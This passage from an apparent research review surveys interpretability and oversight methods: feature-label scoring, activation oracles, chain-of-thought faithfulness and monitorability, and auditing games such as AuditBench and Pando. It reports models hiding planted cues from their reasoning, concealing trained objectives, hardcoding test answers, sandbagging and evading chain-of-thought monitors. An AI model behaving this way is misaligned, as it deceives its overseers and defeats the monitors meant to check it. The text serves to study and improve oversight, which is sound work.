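Other pipelines also leak the answers. The current version of delphi, a widely used open-source tool, always marks the same position in non-activating passages, and a rule based on that position scored 0.978. OpenAI's simulation files list each neuron's five most activating passages first. Predicting activity on those five and nowhere else gives a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations.

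This evidence doesn't prove that the language models exploited the leaks. GPT-4 never saw the order of OpenAI's passages. On Neuronpedia, Chen looked at the few items where the middle-token rule gives the wrong answer, 16 for each of three scorers, and the scorers mostly got them right. Chen also didn't show that the leak causes features to be ranked in the wrong order. For 49 features, one scorer's results on the cropped passages correlated with how well the crop alone predicted the answer (0.51), but more closely with its results on clean passages (0.73). That test used only one scorer and might have missed modest changes in the ranking. The leak still makes it hard to tell whether a score such as 0.84 is good, because a rule that ignores the label can score higher.

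The most encouraging result in the paper also came from the clean passages. Chen cut 64-token windows from ordinary web text at random positions, so that a token's position would not reveal the answer, and ran simulation with real labels and with labels shuffled between features. A commercial decision model called Jev reached a correlation of 0.331 with real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. An open 8-billion-parameter model reached 0.194 and 0.019. Real labels therefore carry some information about what activates a feature, but not much, since a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in activity from token to token.

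### Telling a bad label from a bad feature

A low score has at least two possible causes. The SAE may have produced a feature with no coherent pattern, which no label could describe, or the feature may be coherent but the label wrong. DECODE is an interactive system for telling these cases apart. Kim and colleagues applied it to 16,384 features from Gemma-2-9b. Three language models each supplied a label for every feature, and a scoring model and a text-similarity program together gave each label three scores, making nine per feature.

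An expert first looks at pairs of similar features and removes those that split a concept incoherently. For each remaining feature, the expert reads the activating passages, decides what they share, and then checks whether the labels agree. Checking the labels last makes the expert less likely to read their meaning into the passages. If the labels fail, the expert records whether they omit a surface pattern such as a common word ending, omit a context such as topic or tone, or describe a feature that has no pattern. A classifier trained on these decisions then makes the same kinds of decisions about features that nobody inspected.

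A label that missed a word ending needs to be replaced, while a feature without a pattern may need a new SAE. But DECODE has no ground truth either, so it relies on agreement between models instead. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the three models may share biases, and one of them, Llama 3.1 70B, also did the scoring. If several scores are based on the same flawed test passages, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, so it would be sensible to add Chen's label-free rules.

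### Active features and effective ones

Overseers who want to correct a model need to know what happens when they change a feature, and they can't learn that from a label that only describes the passages that activate it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example from Gemma-2-9B. After "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. They ranked features by a statistical measure of how closely their activity is associated with the answer. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering it.

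Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their results, but the wider pattern supports it. On four combinations of model and SAE, they predicted whether ablating a single feature would raise or lower the probability of the answer. When the ablation had some effect, predictions based on how activity and answers varied together had the right sign in 17% to 35% of cases, which is worse than chance. This may be partly because the probe behind these predictions reads only the last position, so it predicts no change for a feature that is never active there. Predictions based on the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the activations, had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases.

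The gap has a mathematical cause: ordinary prompts only show how the output varies along the directions in which their activations vary. An intervention may push the activation in a direction the prompts didn't cover, and two networks that give the same outputs on every observed prompt can respond to that push in opposite ways. In the experiments, nearly all of a typical edit lay outside the directions the prompts covered, though each group contained at most eleven prompts and so couldn't have covered many. Computing the gradient takes one extra pass through the network for each prompt and requires access to the weights, which an outside auditor may not have.

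### Descriptions in free text

Some researchers train language models to describe activations directly instead of using fixed dictionaries. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models, called oracles, to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle receives a few placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the software rescales an activation from the model under study to match the size of the oracle's own activation, then adds the two. The oracle learned from about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, yes/no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words just before or after the activations.

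In one test, researchers trained models to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. This is impressive because the oracle had received no activations from models with secrets before the test. But an overseer who relied on it would have got a wrong answer or none the other 79% of the time.

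Activation oracles write fluently, which makes their wrong answers hard to recognise. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that when an oracle correctly explained why a reasoning model had changed its mind, it seemed mostly to be repeating keywords from the nearby text. On topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle answered mostly from its own knowledge. A post on the same work, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, says that the oracle answered these questions more readily when given no activations, and that oracles tend to give vague or invented answers instead of expressing uncertainty. Oracles did better on narrower tasks closer to their training, and the post attributes the problems to the training rather than the basic idea. Removing the activations and asking again is an easy control, similar to shuffling labels.

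Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this with two copies of the model under study. The "verbalizer" turns an activation $h$ into a paragraph $z$, and the "reconstructor" turns the paragraph back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for reducing the error

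$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstruction. Before this stage, both copies practise on summaries written by another language model, which is largely why the paragraphs come out readable. The finished versions explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

The error term does not reward true descriptions, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic report that the descriptions make false claims about the input text at a substantial rate. The rate stayed roughly flat during training, although the descriptions became more informative. Most false claims were on the right subject. For a text about Korean historical records, one description mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the text never named. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring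 tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

Such false details may survive because they help the reconstructor. The name of a Korean chronicle indicates that the activation relates to Korean court history, whether or not the chronicle appears in the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues more generally that a sentence can identify an activation without explaining what it does, and that identification is enough for the reconstructor. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a similar idea on 40 conversations. The true description of an activation scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When compared with fluent copies of itself with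 one, two or four claims made false, it scored higher only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that invented content grew during training, whereas its rate stayed flat at Anthropic. They used different models (Qwen, Gemma and Apertus), which may explain the difference. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards a description for how well it captures the whole range of activations that would fit it, rather than a single best guess. They report that Flow-NLA curbs the growth in invented content without making the descriptions less useful.

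All these error rates concern claims about the input, which anyone can check by reading it. A claim that the model suspects a test can't be checked that way, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edit descriptions and measure whether the model's behaviour changes. They took the description of an activation from the end of a line of verse, changed "rabbit" to "mouse", made matching changes to related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations changed the rhyme the model was going to use about half the time. In another experiment, the model's instructions rewarded even numbers, but a user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model much more likely to give an odd number. These interventions support the particular descriptions that were edited, but they give little reason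 to trust other descriptions the verbalizer writes.

### What a label entitles a reader to believe

Suppose a dashboard labels a feature "drug doses" and gives the label a detection score of 0.85, because the scoring model was right on 85% of the passages that activate the feature and 85% of those that don't. Suppose also that one passage in 1,000 activates the feature. Out of 100,000 passages, 100 activate it, and the label fits 85 of them. The label also seems to fit 15% of the other 99,900, or 14,985. So when the feature is active, the passage probably concerns drug doses. But of the 15,070 passages that seem to fit the label, only 85, or about 0.6%, activate the feature. The usual test doesn't reveal this, because half of its passages activate the feature.

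The scorer would have mistaken some of those 14,985 passages for mentions of doses, so 0.6% may well be too low. Even so, an overseer who sees the feature activate has a decent reason to open the transcript and look for a dose. If it doesn't activate, they can't conclude that nobody discussed one, unless somebody has tested the feature on passages about doses, including unusual ones.

Even the modest inference is justified only if the score beats both shuffled labels and the best rule that ignores the label, on text resembling the conversations being monitored. The label gives no reason to expect that ablating the feature will stop the model from discussing doses. The quickest way to find out is to ablate it and ask the model about a dose.

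## Models' own accounts of their reasoning

A model writes its chain of thought in ordinary language, so the text needs no feature labels. It is usually the easiest explanation for an overseer to get. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez, Wu and colleagues estimate how often researchers present chain of thought as a way to interpret a model. They found this in 244 of 1,000 recent papers that built chain of thought into a model or dataset. The share was 38% for medical papers (16 of 42) and 63% for papers on autonomous systems (17 of 27), though these percentages are rough because the groups are small.

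Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and they disclose everything relevant. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition is looser, since an accurate record of bad reasoning would meet it. Some chains meet neither definition. In one example, a model calculates the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12. It writes that the long side is 16, but then adds 13 instead and gives the correct answer of 30. The written steps would give 33, so the model must have corrected the error outside the text.

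### The hint experiment

Most chains contain no such visible slip, and nobody knows the true reasons behind the answer. The hint experiment gets round this by planting a reason:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the questions on which the model switches to the hinted answer.
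4. Count how many of the chains of thought for those questions acknowledge the cue.

If the model switches its answer on 30 questions out of 100 and mentions the cue on 12 of those 30, the mention rate is 40%, since the other 70 questions are excluded. The experiment assumes that the cue caused each switch, which is reasonable when switches are common. But *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, so a single switch could be chance. Asking the original question several times would show how often the model gives the same answer without the cue.

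Turpin and colleagues made the experiment well known in 2023, using the order of the answer options as the cue. They reordered the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the right answer was always in the same position, say B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B on the new question and gave detailed arguments for it without mentioning the pattern. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on one set of tasks.

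Those models had not been trained to reason at length before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two that had. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue 25% of the time in those tests, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long, careful-looking account was no sign that the model had disclosed the cue. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier cases in which a reasoning model used a hint while denying that it could see one.

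### Mention rates for newer models

Young repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, most of them much newer. He used 498 questions and six kinds of cue. The five kinds that add text to the prompt caused 10,276 switches. Two automatic judges then classified the chains. The first, Claude Sonnet 4, assessed whether the model's argument depended on the cue. The second accepted any chain containing telltale phrases such as "professor believes" and passed the rest to a panel of three language models.

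| Model | Mention rate, Claude Sonnet 4 | Mention rate, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| All 12 models | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 models with Claude as judge and first with the keyword method. The ranking of the cues also changes. With Claude as judge, models acknowledged the professor only 53.9% of the time, the second-lowest rate for any cue, but with the keyword method the rate was 97.3%, the highest. Presumably, models often mention the professor in their reasoning and then present the answer as their own conclusion. Young's conclusion that models are least open about social pressure holds only with Claude, the stricter judge.

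DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% here and 39% in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that his cues were more explicit, that his judge was more lenient, and that the model may have changed in the meantime. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) adds that where and how a cue reaches the model also matter. A mention rate therefore depends on the cue and the judge as well as the model, and an overseer can't apply it to a different cue. The overall 69.7% also depends partly on the mix of cues. Two cues, a leaked grading key and an answer obtained by unauthorised access, accounted for 59% of the switches and had the highest mention rates. Weighting the five cues equally lowers the figure to about 63%.

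Young also searched for keywords separately in the reasoning and in the final answer shown to the user. On average, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the cue, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as suppression, which seems too strong, because the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer and a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, an overseer who sees only final answers would miss most of these mentions.

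The experiment may be harder to run on newer models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that better models stop falling for planted cues, which leaves no cases to count. They quote Anthropic's document on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company acknowledges that it had no viable dedicated test of reasoning faithfulness. Not every model has this problem, since those in Young's study still followed the cues between 20% and 45% of the time on average.

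### What a missing mention proves

Any readable account of a network leaves things out, so Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain of thought that doesn't mention the cue may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, finding that when the cue changed a model's answer, at least 80% of the chains didn't mention it. They then examined those chains in other ways.

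The most informative of these tests separates two routes by which a cue can affect an answer. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after question $x$ and chain $c$. Let $x_h$ be the question with the cue added, and $c_h$ the chain that the model writes when it sees the cue. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

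Suppose a model gives the hinted answer with probability 0.10 when it has the original question and its original chain of thought. Adding the cue to the question but keeping that chain raises the probability to 0.40, a direct effect of 0.30. Removing the cue but using the chain the model wrote when the cue was present raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.50, an indirect effect of 0.40. In this example, much of the cue's influence passes through the chain of thought, even if the chain never mentions the cue.

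Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor cue had a clear indirect effect for all three models on every task. The cue changed the written argument, which then changed the answer. When the cue was an answer key hidden in the question's formatting, the direct effect generally dominated, which looks more like a model reaching an answer first and justifying it afterwards.

Another of their arguments is weaker. They sampled many chains for each question and counted how often at least one mentioned the cue. For one model with the professor cue, this rose to nearly 90% with 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that the model usually registered the cue but left it out for lack of room. But the measure can only rise with more attempts. A model that mentions the cue in 13% of its chains will do so at least once in 16 attempts about 89% of the time ($1 - 0.87^{16}$). The automatic judge was also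 inaccurate. It found only 31% of the real mentions, and most of the mentions it reported were false. Some of the other tests gave the same results on chains with no cue words, so those results don't depend on the judge.

The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful explanations matters for a theory of how models reason, but it helps an overseer much less. The overseer needs to know that deleting the mention of the professor would change the answer, and will not guess this from reading a page of chemistry reasoning that ends with the answer "C".

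### Contradictions without planted hints

People seldom write prompts containing false tips from professors, so the hint experiment could exaggerate the problem. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning on plain factual questions. They asked each question in both orders, for example whether film A came out later than film B and then whether B came out later than A, so exactly one of the two answers should be "yes".

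In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash first had to say whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts. When the question was reversed, it wrongly answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts, in one case arguing that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. Each argument looks passable alone, but together they show that the model applied neither rule consistently. In other pairs, models changed the facts between answers, giving the same film two different release dates.

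Arcuschin and colleagues tested 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten attempts at each question, and set strict conditions for counting a pair as unfaithful. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type, and its errors in the pair had to be in the same direction. By these criteria, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.5% of pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.4% and DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short allowance for reasoning, was unfaithful on two pairs (0.04%).

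That last result is for the model that mentioned hints only 25% of the time. The two figures are compatible, because one is a share of all question pairs and the other is a share of the cases in which a cue had already worked. But an overseer who saw only one figure would judge the model's honesty very differently from an overseer who saw only the other.

The models may not have decided first and found reasons later. Changing the order of the names might change which facts a model recalls, and therefore its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues consider this less likely, in part because probes could partly detect the lean towards "yes" or "no" before the reasoning began. Like other results from probes, this is only suggestive. Passing the test also proves little, because a model can answer every pair consistently and still give the wrong reasons.

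### When explanations help people predict

Mayne and colleagues ran a counterfactual simulatability test with the baseline that the 2023 experiments lacked. The predictor, another language model, saw the original question and answer and guessed the answer to a similar question, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

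$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is 9/30, or 30%.

The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most pairs described a real case from a dataset, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and a second case that differed in at most two details. Explanations helped for every model, with gains between 11% and 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points in plain accuracy. Using the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for the user led to the same conclusion.

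Part of this gain doesn't come from self-knowledge. Predictors did almost as well when Mayne and colleagues swapped in an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones, and the differences were smaller in the other families. So around nine-tenths of the benefit came from a sensible argument for the answer, which any capable model could supply. The remaining gain appeared in all five families, which suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that outsiders can't see.

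Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It continued straight and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Gains were lowest on such dilemmas, at 6%, and highest on diabetes diagnosis, at 43%. These are averages over yes/no decisions in which the models had no obvious reason to mislead anyone. Mayne and colleagues say that an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

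Developers could also train models to give better accounts. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward chains that let a second model predict the first model's answer to a changed question. They applied the method to planted cues and to ordinary variations, such as replacing "most" with "least". For cues they scored the second model as a monitor, using

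$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}}$$

where TPR is the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags, and TNR is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly leaves alone. Training raised this by about 35 points. On the ordinary variations, prediction accuracy rose by 2 points.

The gap between the two gains is large, but the comparison is inexact because they use different scales and Hase and Potts deliberately picked variations that were surprising to the second model. Training also didn't help with cues against an answer, which suggests that the model learned to report a particular kind of influence more than its reasons in general. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to predict their own behaviour, cites the gap as evidence that results with hints may overstate performance elsewhere.

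### Accounts that are good enough for a monitor

A chain of thought is monitorable if it contains enough for a person or program to detect a problem, whatever else it omits or gets wrong. For example, if a coding agent writes that it will edit the tests because they keep failing, then gives a false reason for its choice of software library, its account is partly unfaithful, but anyone reading it can catch the cheating. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that whether a chain is monitorable is a more useful question for developers than whether it is entirely faithful. METR compares the chain to a scratchpad that the model uses for planning and memory. If a harmful plan takes more steps than the model can manage without writing, the plan should appear on the scratchpad.

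*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) rates a model's chain of thought on legibility, which is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to produce the output. These ratings can warn that monitorability is declining, but they aren't designed to catch a model that deliberately writes a harmless-looking chain of thought.

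A more direct method tests a monitor on cases where the experimenters know whether the problem is present. The monitor, usually another language model, reads each chain of thought and flags the suspicious ones. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) multiplies the monitor's true positive rate by its true negative rate, which gives the square of the G-mean. A monitor that catches 80% of the bad cases and clears 90% of the good ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that guesses by coin toss scores 0.25. The monitor should also do better with the chain of thought than without it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) defines the uplift from monitoring as the improvement over reading the prompt alone.

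A high score depends on the monitor as well as the model, and a better monitor might find more in the same text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a research agenda for the field, warns that an accurate monitor may not prevent harm. False alarms are one practical difficulty, since the monitor that scores 0.72 would flag 100,000 of every million innocent transcripts.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) challenges the scratchpad argument. It found that two small models, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3-4B, gave the hinted answer to some questions when they wrote a chain of thought but not when they answered directly. Monitoring failures on these questions can't all be cases where the model had already chosen its answer and wrote the chain of thought only to justify it.

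### The decline reported for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra*, published on 3 September 2026, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The accompanying system card calls the drop in monitorability a "substantial decrease", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI concludes that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions.

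Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, so it shows much more about what Astra can do when instructed than about what it does unprompted. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have misbehaved less often, but if the flagging system relied partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could come from Astra revealing less there. The flag count alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

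Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before producing any text. The safety experts Fortune spoke to feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until models did all their reasoning in a form that nobody can read, though they did not necessarily blame it for making Astra harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting nonprofit, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

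## Experiments on whether the tools help investigators

A faithful explanation may still be useless to the person who reads it. The most direct way to test whether a tool helps is to give it to some investigators, give others the same task without it, and compare how much each group finds or predicts. Researchers call the difference uplift. The comparison needs a strong baseline, because investigators can learn a lot about a language model just by talking to it. Methods that use only the model's inputs and outputs are called black-box methods, and those that read or change its activations or weights are called white-box methods.

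### Auditing games

In an auditing game, investigators try to find a behaviour that the experimenters trained into a model. Researchers call a model trained this way a "model organism", after the flies and mice that biologists study. The experimenters know what the behaviour is, so they can score the investigators' answers.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a game in which human teams tried to find a language model's hidden objective. They had trained the model to please the reward model, the program that scores a chatbot's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four blinded teams found the objective. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), teams succeeded by inspecting sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, one of several techniques in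 the game.

People can therefore uncover a hidden objective, at least sometimes. We can't tell from the game how much any one tool contributed, because only four teams played and they had several techniques to choose from. Nor can anyone play twice, since they would already know the answer. Later researchers avoided this problem by having AI agents investigate the same model. Sheshadri and colleagues also describe another 2025 game, in which some models deliberately underperformed on tests and black-box access wasn't enough to identify them.

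### AuditBench: 56 models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger game for AI investigators. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained some copies on 3,000 chat transcripts that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about an AI system that behaves this way. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using either a weaker or a stronger method. They made one model for each combination of behaviour, training data and method of discouraging confession, 56 in total.

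The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

Three of the extra tools were simple black-box methods. In text completion, the investigator has the model continue raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's reply. None helped when Haiku used them unaided, with success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%. But when a second language model generated many varied prompts for each method and returned all the results together, success rose to 58.0% for text completion,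 53.2% for user sampling and 51.6% for prefilling.

White-box tools did worse than these, although they sometimes beat plain chat. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, success averaged 46.9% with a white-box tool and 40.2% without. On transcript-trained models with the same weaker training, it hardly changed. On models with the stronger training, white-box tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average. Activation oracles were among the most useful, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model. (The logit lens converts activations from the middle of a network into the words the model would produce if it stopped there.)

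Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did help in some cases. One document-trained model criticised proposed AI regulations whenever a user asked about specific legislation. Haiku discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone. With an SAE, it found features about AI governance and criticism of government, asked the model about AI policy, and succeeded in eight runs. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and 15 with prefilling with generated prompts. However, this behaviour was among the six on which the researchers had developed their tools, and all 12 models used for development had the weaker training against confession. The advantage of white-box tools on such models may therefore be somewhat inflated.

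Some of the black-box tools' success may also be an artefact of how the models were trained. A model that learned its behaviour from documents will readily write more of them, which may be why text completion with generated prompts succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the document-trained models with the weaker training. On transcript-trained models with the stronger training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat.

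### Useful evidence that investigators don't use

Some tools produced relevant evidence that didn't help the investigator, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. This was partly because the investigator neglected some tools. For example, Haiku never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it used prefilling, it often wrote an opening that the model under investigation would probably have produced anyway.

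Other tools distracted Haiku. Honesty steering, which adds a direction associated with honest answers to a model's activations, is meant to make the model's answers more truthful. But the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, Haiku pursued these leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program, had mixed effects. With the summaries, Haiku found a model's habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. But it found a bias about animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 without the summaries.

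Even good evidence can be hard to interpret. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, a strong clue, but Haiku asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Someone who already suspected cheating would probably have recognised the clue at once.

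The scoring is also generous. An overseer who receives ten guesses still has to work out which one, if any, is right, and AuditBench doesn't test whether the investigator could tell the overseer which one that is.

### Pando and the elicitation confounder

An investigator who succeeds with a white-box tool and fails without one may have failed because they didn't ask the model the right question. Suppose one auditor uses a tool to discover that a lending model rejects people by postcode, and a second auditor without the tool misses this. If the model would have stated the rule when asked for its reasons, the experiment overstates what the tool adds. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder and describes an experiment designed to control for it.

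Zhong and colleagues trained 720 small models to make yes/no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields such as colour and release year. A decision tree using one to four of the fields determined each model's answers. For example, a policy-violation model might answer yes only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models learned to give the true reason after each answer, a third learned to give a false reason taken from a tree with entirely different fields, and the rest learned only to answer yes or no.

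The investigators were again language models. They received the studied model's answers to ten randomly chosen inputs and the output of at most one tool on those inputs. GPT-5.1 wrote down the rule it inferred, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 other inputs. In one condition, the extra information was the studied model's own explanation. Zhong and colleagues obtained it by writing "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting the model finish the sentence.

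They also derived a limit on how much a white-box tool can add. Let $D$ be the ten inputs with their answers, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's answer to it. If $\text{Acc}^\star$ is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

$$0 \le \text{Acc}^\star(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^\star(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

The quantity $I$ is the information about the answer that the tool provides and the other sources don't. If it is 0.02 nats (about 0.03 bits), the tool can raise accuracy by at most $\sqrt{0.01}$, or 10 percentage points. If a model has already explained its rule completely and truthfully, $I$ is zero and even a perfect tool adds nothing. An ideal investigator would ignore a useless tool, so the gain can't fall below zero, but real investigators may use one anyway, as honesty steering demonstrated.

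The table shows the percentage of new decisions that investigators predicted correctly. The 90% confidence intervals are roughly ±2 points.

| Information beyond the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
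| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Program that searches decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, their explanations helped more than any white-box tool. When the models gave no explanation or a false one, the gradient and relevance patching, a refined gradient-based attribution method, added about 3 to 5 points. SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

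The program in the last row has no access to the model's internals, yet it did about as well as the gradient. It finds decision trees that fit the ten examples and takes a majority vote among them. It relies on the fact that the rule is a tree, which an overseer wouldn't know. But its score suggests that the language-model investigators left a good deal of information in the examples unused, and that using it fully would have helped nearly as much as looking inside the model.

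Gradients were better at revealing which fields mattered than at helping investigators predict the model's answers. Zhong and colleagues measured how well investigators identified the fields with an F1 score, which is high only if they name most of the right fields and few wrong ones. For models without explanations, relevance patching raised the score from 61.6% to 78.4%. Predictions improved less because investigators also had to infer thresholds, such as how much risk is too much. With four-field trees, every method's prediction accuracy was between about 57% and 61%, and always guessing the more common answer could do nearly as well. A regulator who only wants to know whether a lending model uses postcodes would still care more about the fields than the thresholds.

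The tools also helped most when data were scarce. With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching did about 10 points better than the examples alone.

### Reading the task instead of the decision

To find out why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores that each tool gave to five of the fields in the car-buying models. They calculated how much of the variation in the scores came from differences between the fields, and how much more came from whether the model's rule used the field. The figures were 3% and 56% for relevance patching, and 47% and 2% for the logit lens.

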